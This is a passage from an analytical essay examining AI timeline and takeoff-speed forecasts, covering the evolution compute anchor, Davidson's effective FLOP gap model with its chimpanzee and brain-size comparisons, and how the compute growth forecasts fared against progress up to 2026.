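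A blogger called Meandering Moose went further and proposed simulating molecules, because species evolve through changes in their DNA. He multiplied 10¹⁰ people by 10²⁸ atoms each, added a factor of a million for other life and the environment, and assumed one FLOP per atom per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP, though simulating an atom almost certainly takes far more than one FLOP per second.

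The estimates disagree because nobody knows how simple a simulated environment can be and still produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours on that question before giving up. They also noticed that answering it would defeat the purpose of the anchor, which would then rest on a guess about what evolution could have done without instead of on what evolution did. The environment is the most serious gap in the upper bound, but AI developers may not have to fill it, because text and video are easy to supply as training data.

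### Counting sunlight instead

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to avoid the question of detail by starting from energy. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space. A perfect computer at that temperature could therefore erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a year with the energy the Earth receives.

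He then brought the figure down in steps:

- two OOMs because the Earth is at roughly 300 kelvin
- two or three because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four or five because real systems don't come near the physical limit
- two or three because evolution had no use for most of the sunlight

The steps add up to between ten and thirteen orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. The extremes of his ranges give totals from 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁶. The sunlight is easy to measure, but the allowances depend on judgement as much as Cotra's figures for worms do. The bound also doesn't cover simulating nature on a machine, because simulating a physical process can take much more energy than the process itself.

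Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the bound. People turn energy into thought more efficiently than the average joule of sunlight does, they reasoned, so human efficiency could replace Landauer's limit. Using the energy consumption of the whole body, they arrived at an upper bound near 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, five times lower than the original anchor. (They also give it as 1.67 and 1.79 × 10⁴⁰.)

The figure of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP is hard to reproduce. A human body uses about 100 joules per second. If its brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, each joule yields 10¹³ FLOP, and a billion years of sunlight yields about 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10⁴⁰ requires a further cut of about six orders of magnitude. Erdil's allowance for unused sunlight would supply two or three of them, and the written explanation doesn't account for the rest. The two researchers did the work part-time over two months and warned that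 the conversion from energy to FLOP might be fundamentally flawed. It would be unwise to treat their figure as an improvement on 10⁴¹. Even if it is right, a factor of five is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

### Evolution may have been lucky

Any species that asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will find that it happened on its own planet, even if it failed to happen on nearly every other one. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined what this observer selection effect means for AI in a 2012 paper, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* If human evolution took a lot of luck, rerunning evolution with 10⁴¹ FLOP would probably not produce anything like a human.

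Erdil used Robin Hanson's model of how often civilisations arise to estimate how large a correction this might require. In the model, life has to get through a few very unlikely "hard steps", probably about six but possibly between three and twelve. Hanson's middle scenario has one expanding civilisation for every 10²⁰ planets. The anchor should then apparently go up by twenty orders of magnitude, to account for simulating all the failures.

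The correction is much smaller because one long run is more likely to succeed than many short ones of the same total length. In a hard-steps model, the chance of completing n steps grows as the nth power of the time available, as long as success remains unlikely. With six steps, running evolution about 2,000 times longer multiplies its chance of success by 10²⁰. With three steps, the same increase requires a run about five million times longer. Erdil concluded that the adjustment was probably within six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor between 10⁴¹ and 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

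He also gave a reason for making no adjustment. Hard steps should be spread fairly evenly through the history of life, so the last one probably happened around 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last ten million years, they came too quickly to have been a hard step. This argument again uses the speed of human evolution, but as evidence that the final stretch was easy. It depends heavily on Hanson's model and on whether the important abilities are that recent. Cotra's account of learning, which spans hundreds of millions of generations, suggests that many of them are much older.

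### A wasteful way to search

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because he considered evolution a very inefficient search method. An animal survives and reproduces or it doesn't, and that outcome gives very little information about which of its genes helped. Training a neural network provides far more guidance, because every parameter gets its own correction.

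Evolution's compute still works as an upper bound despite his complaint, because developers should need less compute if they have a better search method than evolution had. Cotra also already gave most of her weight to anchors that require less compute. Moving seven points of probability to those anchors would raise the forecast for 2100 by at most seven points.

Ahuja and Schmidt illustrate the same doubt with a newer model, GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, which is as much computation as Cotra's estimate assigns to two seconds of animal life. Given what GPT-4 can do, it is hard to believe that it needed as much computation as evolution did to reach a given level of intelligence.

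### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the amount of computation evolution used doesn't help predict how much engineers will need, because they will build AI differently and their machines will use computation differently. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would have predicted that human-level AI would arrive as soon as computers could draw 20 watts.

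Yudkowsky's main historical example was Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. As Alexander retells it, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹³ FLOP per second and projected when computers would match it. Computers did so two years early, but human-level AI did not arrive. Cotra's model can explain the failure, since Moravec counted the compute needed to run a mind and ignored the much larger amount needed to train one. This did not reassure Yudkowsky, who argued that if researchers changed their methods after 1988 in ways that ruined Moravec's forecast, they could change them again before 2052 and ruin Cotra's.

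Alexander compares the forecast to a Victorian scientist trying to predict spaceships by extrapolating the size of ocean liners until they are as big as the moon.

Yudkowsky expected new methods to bring the date forward. He did offer a rough biological guess of his own (with some embarrassment, according to Alexander) that training would take an amount of compute somewhere between that of evolution and that of a human childhood. Evolution finds good designs by chance, while a child learns as much as possible from each experience, so better methods would move AI towards the childhood end of the range. Lin also expected a more efficient approach to replace deep learning, but she could imagine it taking well over thirty years to find. They therefore disagreed about whether the change in methods made Cotra's dates too late or too early.

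Shulman and others replied that new algorithms mostly follow hardware, because researchers who get more compute soon find methods that make good use of it. Changes of method therefore needn't undermine a forecast based on compute. Cotra herself claimed only that researchers could probably build a transformative model within a few years of trying, using 2020 methods, all the data they wanted, and some amount of compute between the lifetime and evolution anchors. She acknowledged that her forecasting model wouldn't be much use to somebody who thought this unlikely.

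Karnofsky conceded more, agreeing that nobody was likely to build transformative AI by blind trial and error on enormous tasks. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy and slowly become broader, and he accepted that good training data might be harder to get than compute. He thought the anchors were useful for setting limits on reasonable opinion, which a forecast can do without describing how anyone will build transformative AI.

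Yudkowsky's argument about the most likely date is persuasive. If methods change every decade or so, a projection to 2052 from the methods of 2020 can't be very reliable. His argument weakens the evolution anchor's upper bound on compute much less, because a more efficient method than evolution's would only reduce the compute needed. Lin and Sempere raise a stronger objection to that bound, because they doubt that anyone could rerun evolution with 10⁴¹ FLOP.

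Epoch AI made the more practical objection that nobody can check models of this type against the past or correct them as results come in. The six anchors together span more than twenty orders of magnitude, and such models usually forecast only human-level AI, with no milestones on the way.

### What happened to the last few million years

The hominin analogy depends on roughly the past five million years. That period is less than 1% of the 600 million years in the evolution anchor, and worms did most of the computing then, as they did earlier. If 100,000 hominins had been alive at any one time, each with a brain as powerful as a modern human's, they would have performed about 1.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP over the five million years. This is roughly a six-millionth of the anchor's total, so leaving hominins out would still give an estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

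Someone who finds the analogy convincing could take this as support. All the computation before that point had produced an ape with little influence on the world, and a further six-millionth of that computation produced a species that went to the Moon. An AI project that had got as far as the ape might then be almost finished. Cotra's arithmetic doesn't refute this, because the anchor is a single total for all of evolution and can't show whether ability rose steadily or rose sharply at the end.

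In Cotra's brain-based anchors, the compute needed for training changes smoothly with model size. A model a third as large needs about a seventh of the training compute, a difference of less than one order of magnitude. She also ranked AI systems against animals by size, and expected the models of 2020 to be considerably less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. This is close to Christiano's view that brain size accounts for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Her framework allows for Yudkowsky's missing algorithm only in the 10% probability she set aside for none of the anchors working.

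Her model also stops at the date when someone can afford to train transformative AI, so it doesn't estimate how much warning weaker systems would give. When Tom Davidson extended the model to takeoff speeds in 2023, he had to estimate the gap between those systems and transformative AI, partly by looking at the chimpanzee brain.

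## Davidson's takeoff model and the chimp figures inside it

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. His simulations gave a median of about three years. Most of his evidence comes from economics and machine learning, and he didn't set out to defend the comparison with human evolution.

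### From 20% to 100%

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not turning the wrench. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if adapting the workplace to it would be profitable and take less than a year. AI that could readily do 20% of tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion, since about half of output goes to labour. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

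The other end of Davidson's scale is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI, whether one system or many working together, that can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The full *Takeoff speeds report* has a median training requirement for AGI of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is ten times Cotra's median of 10³⁵ FLOP for transformative AI, because AGI should be harder. The top of Davidson's scale therefore comes from her six anchors, including evolution.

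The effective FLOP gap is the ratio of the effective compute needed for AGI to that needed for AI that can do 20% of tasks. Davidson's best guess was 4 orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% level at 10³² FLOP, but he thought anything from 1 to 8 was plausible. He illustrates the gap with a picture by Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape and AI is a rising flood that has covered arithmetic and chess but not science or art. The gap is how far the water has to rise from covering a fifth of the land to covering the highest peak.

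### Crossing the gap

Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three things:

effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the product of spending, hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. In Cotra's projections, each factor doubles roughly every two and a half years, so effective compute grows by about 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, slowing to 0.26 once spending reaches its ceiling. At the faster rate, crossing a gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes about 11 years.

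Davidson expected much more spending than that. He argued that governments and investors would "wake up" to what AI was worth, which in his model happens when AI can do 6% of tasks. Companies would then train on a larger share of the world's chips, which he thought could rise by another one or two orders of magnitude from its 2030 level. He writes that this share would triple each year, but the growth rate he gives works out to about a doubling. He guessed that chip production would double about every three years, based partly on how fast countries expanded munitions production in the Second World War.

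Research spending would grow too. From past data, Davidson estimated that each doubling of the total ever spent on hardware research had produced roughly five doublings in FLOP per dollar. For software, each doubling of spending had produced only 1.25 doublings in quality. He combined these figures to estimate that crossing a gap of 4 OOMs would take about eight years. The larger share of chips covers one OOM quickly, and the other three are covered at about 0.4 OOMs a year.

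The account so far assumes no help from AI. If AI automates a fraction x of the tasks in some kind of work, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). Having many more AIs than people on the automated tasks raises output further, but only until the human tasks become the bottleneck. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, output can grow by at most a factor of 1/(1 − x)³. Automating a fifth of the work therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating half of it by between 2 and 8.

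The same arithmetic applies to research on chips and algorithms, so AI speeds up its own improvement as it crosses the gap. Modeling investment more carefully, including delays and bottlenecks, lengthened Davidson's best-guess takeoff from eight years to twelve, and adding automation then cut it to five. Davidson then ran the model many times with parameters drawn from ranges. The median takeoff fell to four years because a low training requirement for AGI rules out a large gap, and to three because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

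Davidson then adjusted these results using his own judgement. In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gives his own probabilities, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Time from 20% to 100% of tasks | If AGI needs about 10³⁶ FLOP (median) | If AGI needs about 10³¹ FLOP (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
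| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

Takeoff is faster in the right-hand column partly because the gap can't be as large. Companies would also still be using a small share of the world's chips when they reached the 20% level, so they could cross much of the gap just by buying more.

Davidson put the chance of a takeoff of less than a year at about 15%, even if progress is continuous throughout. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued over whether AI would leap, but in Davidson's model the effective FLOP gap can have much the same effect as a leap without one.

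### Chimpanzees

In Davidson's model, takeoff is fast if the gap between AI that can do a fifth of human cognitive work and AI that can do all of it is narrow. The comparison with human evolution is an argument for a narrow gap. If chimpanzees couldn't do a fifth of this work and humans can do all of it, the gap is no wider than the difference between chimpanzee and human brains.

Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and Davidson treats synapses as a measure of how much computation a brain performs. Tripling the size of an AI model would be a similar step. DeepMind's work on its 2022 language model Chinchilla suggested that training data should grow in proportion to model size, so the larger model also needs three times the data, and therefore about ten times (3 × 3) the training compute. The whole gap could then be one order of magnitude (OOM), which would take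 less than three years to cross even at the pace in Cotra's projections.

The *Takeoff speeds report* is a little less aggressive, adding another factor of three for better "software" in the human brain. This makes the human advantage about tenfold and the increase in training compute a hundredfold. The increase in training compute falls to tenfold if it is measured by the computation a brain performs over a lifetime of learning, since humans and chimpanzees learn for about the same length of time. The chimpanzee comparison therefore gives a gap of one to two orders of magnitude.

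Every step in this argument is weak, starting with what a chimpanzee could do. Christiano objected that evolution never selected chimpanzees for anything like economic work. Davidson accepts this and asks what a chimpanzee could do if evolution had optimised its brain for that work. That is the right question for his purposes, but nobody has run the experiment that would answer it, and the same is true of Ngo's imaginary monkeys, bred to build a civilisation. If a chimpanzee bred for office work could do a fifth of it, the real gap is wider than the difference between the two species.

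Davidson didn't think it was crazy that even rats could perform 20% of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it. Rats have about a hundredth as many synapses as humans, and he allowed another factor of ten for software. If training data grows in proportion to model size, a model a thousand times larger needs a million times the training compute, or 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs). A calculation based on lifetime learning gives 4.5 OOMs. The method therefore yields estimates from 1 to 6 OOMs, depending on the animal. Davidson found the chimpanzee comparison more plausible than the rat comparison and settled on about 3 OOMs.

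The factor of three for software is also a guess, and Yudkowsky would deny that any multiple of hardware could substitute for the better algorithm.

Differences in data may make the gap smaller still. A human's learning period is only one to two times as long as a chimpanzee's, so a model that gets three times the data might gain more than our ancestors did. David Schneider-Joseph, who reviewed the report, looked for biological evidence on this point in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* by comparing the number of neurons in each species' cortex with the age at which its young reach a certain stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist. Great apes have 7.5 to 9 billion cortical neurons and reach it at five months, while humans have about 16 billion and reach it at eight.

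Schneider-Joseph saw a nearly constant learning time of two weeks per billion neurons. His figures fit that only for apes and humans, since monkeys take about six weeks per billion and cats take eight. Even between apes and humans, the number of neurons doubles while learning time rises by 60%. Animals with bigger brains seem to learn for longer, but the evidence that learning time is strictly proportional to neuron count is weak.

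### Brain size and IQ

Davidson made a second calculation from differences among living people, borrowing much of the reasoning from Christiano. After a few hours reading the literature, he concluded that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. This roughly matches a correlation of 0.3 between brain size and IQ. If the standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average, a 10% larger brain goes with an IQ 0.3 standard deviations higher, which is 4.5 points.

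A tenfold increase in brain size equals about 24 successive increases of 10%, since ln(10)/ln(1.1) ≈ 24. At 4.5 IQ points each, these add about 110 points. That would raise someone's IQ from 45, which Davidson judged too low for 20% of economic tasks, to 155, which he judged enough for nearly all of them. If an AI gains as much from size as a brain does, a tenfold larger model is enough to cross the gap. Training that model on proportionally more data takes a hundred times the compute, or 2 orders of magnitude.

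Davidson could easily make this gap smaller. People with bigger brains don't get more years of experience, so perhaps a model ten times larger needs only ten times the compute (1 OOM). Measuring from an IQ of 70 to 125 would also halve the distance. Both changes together leave a gap of half an OOM, and he took the calculation as a whole to suggest about 1 OOM.

This would be hard to defend as a measurement. The 4.5 points come from a correlation that nutrition might partly explain. The men's brains in Alexander's sample varied by a factor of about 1.4, but Davidson extends the slope across a factor of ten. IQ scores also rank people against each other, so there is no reason to think the step from 45 to 55 is the same difference in ability as the step from 145 to 155. Yudkowsky's point about brain damage at very low IQs applies here too.

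Correcting for neuron density would make brain size look more important. Larger human brains have less densely packed neurons, so a brain with 10% more volume has only 7 or 8% more neurons. With this correction, Davidson got 5.8 IQ points for each 10% increase in neurons. But the correction relied on a single study of 94 brains, and he left it out to be conservative.

The calculation's largest flaw is that AI doesn't have the same mix of abilities as a person with a given IQ. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, for example, which somebody with an IQ of 45 can't do. Davidson makes the same point about the chimpanzee comparison, and so he raised the estimate he got from human brain size to 2 or 3 orders of magnitude. Part of his final figure therefore allows for what the calculation ignores.

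### Neurons in differently built brains

Both calculations also assume that the size of a brain and the size of a neural network are roughly comparable. Birds offer a partial test of whether neuron counts are comparable across architectures, because their lineage split from ours more than 300 million years ago. The outer part of a mammal's brain is mostly arranged in six layers, while the neurons in the corresponding part of a bird's brain are grouped in clusters.

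AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) compared two birds with two monkeys. The owl monkey and the grey parrot each have about 1.5 billion neurons, and the squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw each have a little over 3 billion. Seventy-seven online workers and a six-person panel judged the animals' intelligence from descriptions of how they and their close relatives behave in the wild, with most clues to their identity removed. The panel included Christiano and Carl Shulman, whom Davidson credits with many of his core ideas.

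When the researchers weighted each kind of behaviour by how much the participants thought it revealed, the two animals with more neurons scored higher. Neither birds nor monkeys did better as a group. This mildly supports using neuron count as a common measure across birds and monkeys.

But nearly all of the advantage came from tool use. The online workers rated the larger-brained animals more than 3.5 points above the owl monkey on tool use, and almost the same as each other. They rated the owl monkey 1.5 points above the macaw on finding its way and choosing shelter, even though it has half as many neurons. They saw no clear difference in care of the young between the three species they compared.

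The tool-use result is shaky. AI Impacts found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools and counted the behaviour as absent, but few scientists have studied these animals in the wild, and grey parrots do use tools in captivity. The study covered only two pairs of species, and its judges weren't experts in animal behaviour, so it can't show how much ability a doubling of neurons adds, let alone the threefold difference between chimpanzees and humans. It also compares evolved brains, so it gives only indirect evidence about a neural network trained on text.

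### How much the brains count for

Davidson compared the biological estimates with several from machine learning. Training GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much effective compute as training GPT-2. He guessed that once AI could do 20% of language tasks, two more improvements of that size would let it do the rest, which comes to about 5 orders of magnitude, or perhaps 4 with better scaling. In Go, 2,800 Elo points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. Each doubling of training compute had added 300 to 700 points to DeepMind's AlphaGo, so covering that gap takes four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude.

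Differences between tasks suggest a larger gap. Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation implied that language models would need 4 to 5 OOMs less compute to master the easiest test in a set than the hardest. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, was about as large as the first GPT model but took some 20,000 times as much compute to train. Some jobs may also need training with long horizons, in Cotra's sense, and lengthening the horizon from ten seconds to a month adds 5 OOMs of training compute.

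The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each consideration a weight from 1 to 5.

| Factor | What it suggests about the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for AGI | Limits the gap from above | 5 |
| What the best AI could do in 2022 | Limits where the gap can start | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Differences in compute between domains | About 5 OOMs (more than 3, and 8 is plausible) | 4 |
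| Gains from compute within one domain | About 5 OOMs (more than 4) | 3 |
| Animal brain size | About 3 OOMs (1 is plausible) | 2 |
| Human brain size | 2 to 3 OOMs (0.5 is plausible) | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller | 4 |

The last row concerns how the tasks within a job depend on each other. If it is hard to hand over a fifth of a job without reorganising the rest, AI may not be able to do 20% of tasks in practice until it can do nearly all of them.

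Davidson reached his 4 OOMs partly by averaging an adjusted version of this table. As an illustration, take the five rows with numbers as they stand, counting "more than 5" as 5 and "2 to 3" as 2.5. The third column uses the speed in Cotra's projections, and the last uses the faster median of about 1.3 OOMs a year in Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*

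| Rows used | Weighted average | Years at 0.36 OOMs a year | Years at 1.3 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 4.2 OOMs | 12 | 3.2 |
| The three from machine learning | 5 OOMs | 14 | 3.8 |
| The two from biology | 2.7 OOMs | 7.5 | 2.1 |

Using only the brain evidence gives a takeoff about half as long as using only the machine evidence. Leaving the brain evidence out of the average has a much smaller effect, lengthening takeoff by two years at the slower speed and about seven months at the faster one. The hominin analogy had been central to the argument for a sudden takeoff, but in Davidson's model it is part of one row, which has a weight of 2.

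Biology affects the estimate more through the top row, which has a weight of 5. If AGI needed only 10³⁰ FLOP, Davidson's best guess for the gap would fall to 2 or 3 OOMs, and at 10³⁸ or more it would rise to 5 or 6. Those training requirements come from Cotra's brain and evolution anchors, so the forecast would still include biological assumptions if the chimpanzee comparison were rejected.

### Averages and lower bounds

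Davidson concedes that the chimpanzee and IQ arguments treat intelligence as a single scale. By his rough estimate, people have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, because most of it was farming, but the machines that did this were nowhere near able to do the rest. AI could likewise use strengths such as memory and tireless attention to take over a fifth of today's tasks long before it could do the others.

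Schneider-Joseph went further, arguing that the gap runs from the easiest task for AI to the hardest, and that a comparison along one scale can only give a lower bound on it, possibly a very loose one. When several lower bounds disagree, he reasoned, it makes sense to use the highest rather than the average. This rule removes both brain-size rows from the table, because the machine-learning rows are all higher, and leaves a gap of at least 5 OOMs.

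I find this convincing as a criticism of the averaging. Davidson says that both comparisons underestimate the gap, and adding something to each before averaging is a rough way to correct for that. The difficulty of automating part of a job is a reason to expect a smaller gap, but it doesn't depend on the comparison with chimpanzees.

Schneider-Joseph also explains why the original analogy might mislead. Primate brains are built alike, so a primate brain that grew steadily would overtake humans at nearly everything over about a doubling in size. An AI is built differently and will probably pass us in some fields long before others. He doesn't consider this conclusive, because a system far enough ahead in some fields might use those strengths to make up for its weaknesses elsewhere, much as people outrun cheetahs by building cars.

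### What the model can't represent

Schneider-Joseph favored a larger gap but still thought there was a good chance that takeoff would come sooner and go faster than in Davidson's model. A new prompting method or kind of network might supply most of what was missing within a few years. The model can represent such a discovery only as a multiplier on compute.

He had evidence against using a fixed multiplier. Published scaling curves for two kinds of language model, the older LSTM and the transformer, cross at about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, after which the transformer's advantage keeps growing. By his formula, that advantage is equivalent to about ten times the compute at 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,400 times at 10³⁶, though the second figure is far beyond the range anyone has measured. Still, this change of algorithm seems to matter more as models grow, and a takeoff model that omits this effect will underestimate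 some of the gains from new ideas.

A more mundane problem is that the model's code calculates the compute needed for the easiest tasks from the size of the gap. If the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson assumed, while the requirement for automating 20% of tasks stays at 10³² FLOP, the code lowers the requirement for automating 5% of tasks by a factor of about twelve. Investors in the model then wake up to AI's potential more than two years earlier. There is no reason why a higher requirement for the hardest tasks should lower the requirement for the easiest ones.

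Davidson described his research on the gap as "fairly shallow". AI Impacts had found that programs took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and checkers, and he listed this finding as an unresolved tension. He suggested that the gap might be at the high end of his range, or that progress in games might have been slow because spending on them grew slowly and AI wasn't yet helping with the research.

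He also considered the hominin analogy in its original form, as evidence that a new technique could suddenly make AI improve much faster. Christiano's reply depends on evolution not having selected for technology, so Davidson imagined a case where that reply would fail. In this case, evolution has been selecting for speed. It produces cheetahs and falcons, and then, by accident, a slow, two-legged animal that goes on to build cars and rockets. The sudden gain is in speed, the trait evolution was selecting for.

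Davidson thought such a history would be two or three times as likely in a world where AI can make that kind of leap. Someone who began with a 10% probability that AI can do so would move to between 18% and 25%. He considered this a small change, since the history is imaginary and only one example, and AI research doesn't consist of a single enormous training run. Christiano's bound gives the same factor of two or three if q, the chance that the rise of humans would have looked sudden anyway, is between a third and a half.

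## How the compute forecasts compared with progress to 2026

By 2026 there were several years of data for checking the growth rates in Davidson's and Cotra's models, though not Davidson's imaginary history of cheetahs and falcons. Effective compute had grown much faster than either Cotra or Davidson expected. Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives this as the main reason Cotra's forecast of the early 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. His figures come from a report card on Davidson's model that John Crox published in 2025, using Epoch AI's measurements.

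### Spending, chips and training time

Alexander adds longer training runs as a fourth source of growth in effective compute, alongside spending, the price of compute and algorithmic progress.

| Growth per year | In the forecasts | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training runs | Cotra: $1 billion by 2025, then 1.4× | about 2.5× |
| FLOP per dollar | about 1.3× | 1.35× to 1.6× |
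| Length of training runs | left out | rising |
| Physical compute (the first three together) | Davidson: about 1.9× | 3.6× (Alexander), 4× to 5× (Crox) |
| Algorithmic progress | about 1.3× | about 3× |
| Effective compute | 2.3× to 2.5×, or 3.6× according to Alexander | 10.7× (Alexander), about 12× (Crox) |

The later estimates come from separate analyses, so the rows don't multiply exactly.

Spending was the boldest part of Cotra's forecast, and it held up well. If a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and the price of compute halved twice by 2025, the billion-dollar training run she forecast would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about four thousand times as much as GPT-3. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the blog that published the retrospective, credits her with predicting the size of 2025's largest model almost exactly. Another reader had assumed in 2020 that she was confusing venture capital with the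 debt markets, because that much money would have to come from debt. Lenders then put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. She may also have had some luck, since much of the investment followed the success of ChatGPT, which nobody could have counted on in 2020.

Neither forecaster included the length of training runs. Longer runs can raise compute for a while, but Epoch AI expects progress in hardware and software to limit their length. A company that starts a long run commits itself to the chips and algorithms available at the time, and a rival that starts later with better ones can overtake it. In the simplest version of this argument, a run of length L that must finish by a fixed date delivers effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), where g is the combined rate of progress. The best length is then 1/g. If FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms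 improve by a factor of three, g is about 1.4 and the best run lasts a little under nine months.

Chip supply also limits the growth of training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, those runs will need a rising share of the world's chips or will have to last longer. Davidson's model caps that share at 10%.

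### A doubtful figure for the forecasts

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. This looks like a mistake, because he gives the same figure for the observed growth in physical compute alone. Crox puts the original rate in Davidson's model at a factor of about 2.5.

Cotra's date of 2052 also rules out 3.6 as her average. Her median requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP is 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 10²³. To reach it in the 32 years to 2052, effective compute has to grow about 2.4 times a year. At 3.6 times a year, it would reach that level in about 2042. Cotra also expected spending to rise quickly up to 2025 and more slowly afterwards, which makes a single growth figure for both forecasters even less useful.

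If the expected total was 2.5, Davidson also underestimated the growth of physical compute by nearly a factor of two each year. Algorithmic progress then accounts for a little under 60% of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, compared with nearly 80% using Alexander's 3.6. It is the largest source of error with either figure, but Alexander's figure understates the other errors.

### One study of image classifiers

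Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also notes that she put most of her effort into estimating the compute requirement and relatively little into growth rates.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, trained each one until it matched AlexNet, a leading network from 2012, and counted the FLOP this took. The 2019 classifier needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. Across the six, the requirement halved roughly every 16 months, or an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. They also reported that the time software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months over two decades. Cotra knew of one other systematic attempt, Katja Grace's 2013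 survey of six fields. She didn't examine it in detail, but Christiano told her it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then assumed slower progress than the classifiers had shown. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but not at a transformative model that nobody has built, and that such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. The 30% a year that Alexander reports corresponds to a halving time of about 2.6 years. This adjustment accounts for roughly a third of her error on algorithms. The rest comes from the study's figure, since even 1.7 times a year is far below 3. A reply on Astral Codex Ten also says that she would still have been much too late if she had rounded that figure the other way.

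The study is limited because it measured progress against a fixed target, AlexNet's performance. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. By 2019 matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the large reductions in compute for that task, while many remained to be found at the frontier.

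One reader asked whether the frontier would slow down in the same way. He was told that efforts to reduce the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability should run into diminishing returns, but that researchers may keep finding large savings as they move on to harder levels. It is unclear which of these cases building AGI resembles more, so the recent rate may not last.

The threefold figure is uncertain too. Epoch AI had few data points, combined different tests, and couldn't separate better algorithms from better training data. Some improvements help only one family of models, which would make the estimate too high. Others, like the transformer, help more as models grow, which would make it too low. Crox used 1.5 times a year in his most conservative scenario and thought that new training methods for reasoning might raise the rate to something like 10 times a year. Over five years,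 the compute needed for a given result would fall by a factor of about 8 at 1.5 times a year, 240 at threefold, and 100,000 at tenfold.

Cotra gave algorithmic progress a single value for each anchor, rather than a range. Marius Hobbhahn criticised this in 2022, and it helps explain why her model gave dates as early as today's typical forecast less than a 10% chance. Nostalgebraist, a blogger, had also noticed that her figure had little support. His main objection was that the forecast depended on Moore's law continuing, but this turned out to matter much less.

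A less charitable explanation is that social pressure determined the answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if a faster rate had produced an embarrassingly early date. A commenter pointed out that when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she made about five changes and none of them was simply faster algorithmic progress, so the model could have been adjusted all along. But she openly published the original figure as a weak guess, and hardly any other data existed. Readers could also change the figure themselves, and one says the report moved him from about 2050 to about 2030, the date he got with his own numbers.

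### What moved the date to 2030

Alexander says that Davidson's model gave a median of 2043 and gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox made two changes and started from a date of 2040.

| Version of Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Observed growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement for AGI | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

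Crox then built scenarios by hand, some with slower growth after 2025. Their dates ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030. The growth rates alone extend the model's dates only to about 2034.

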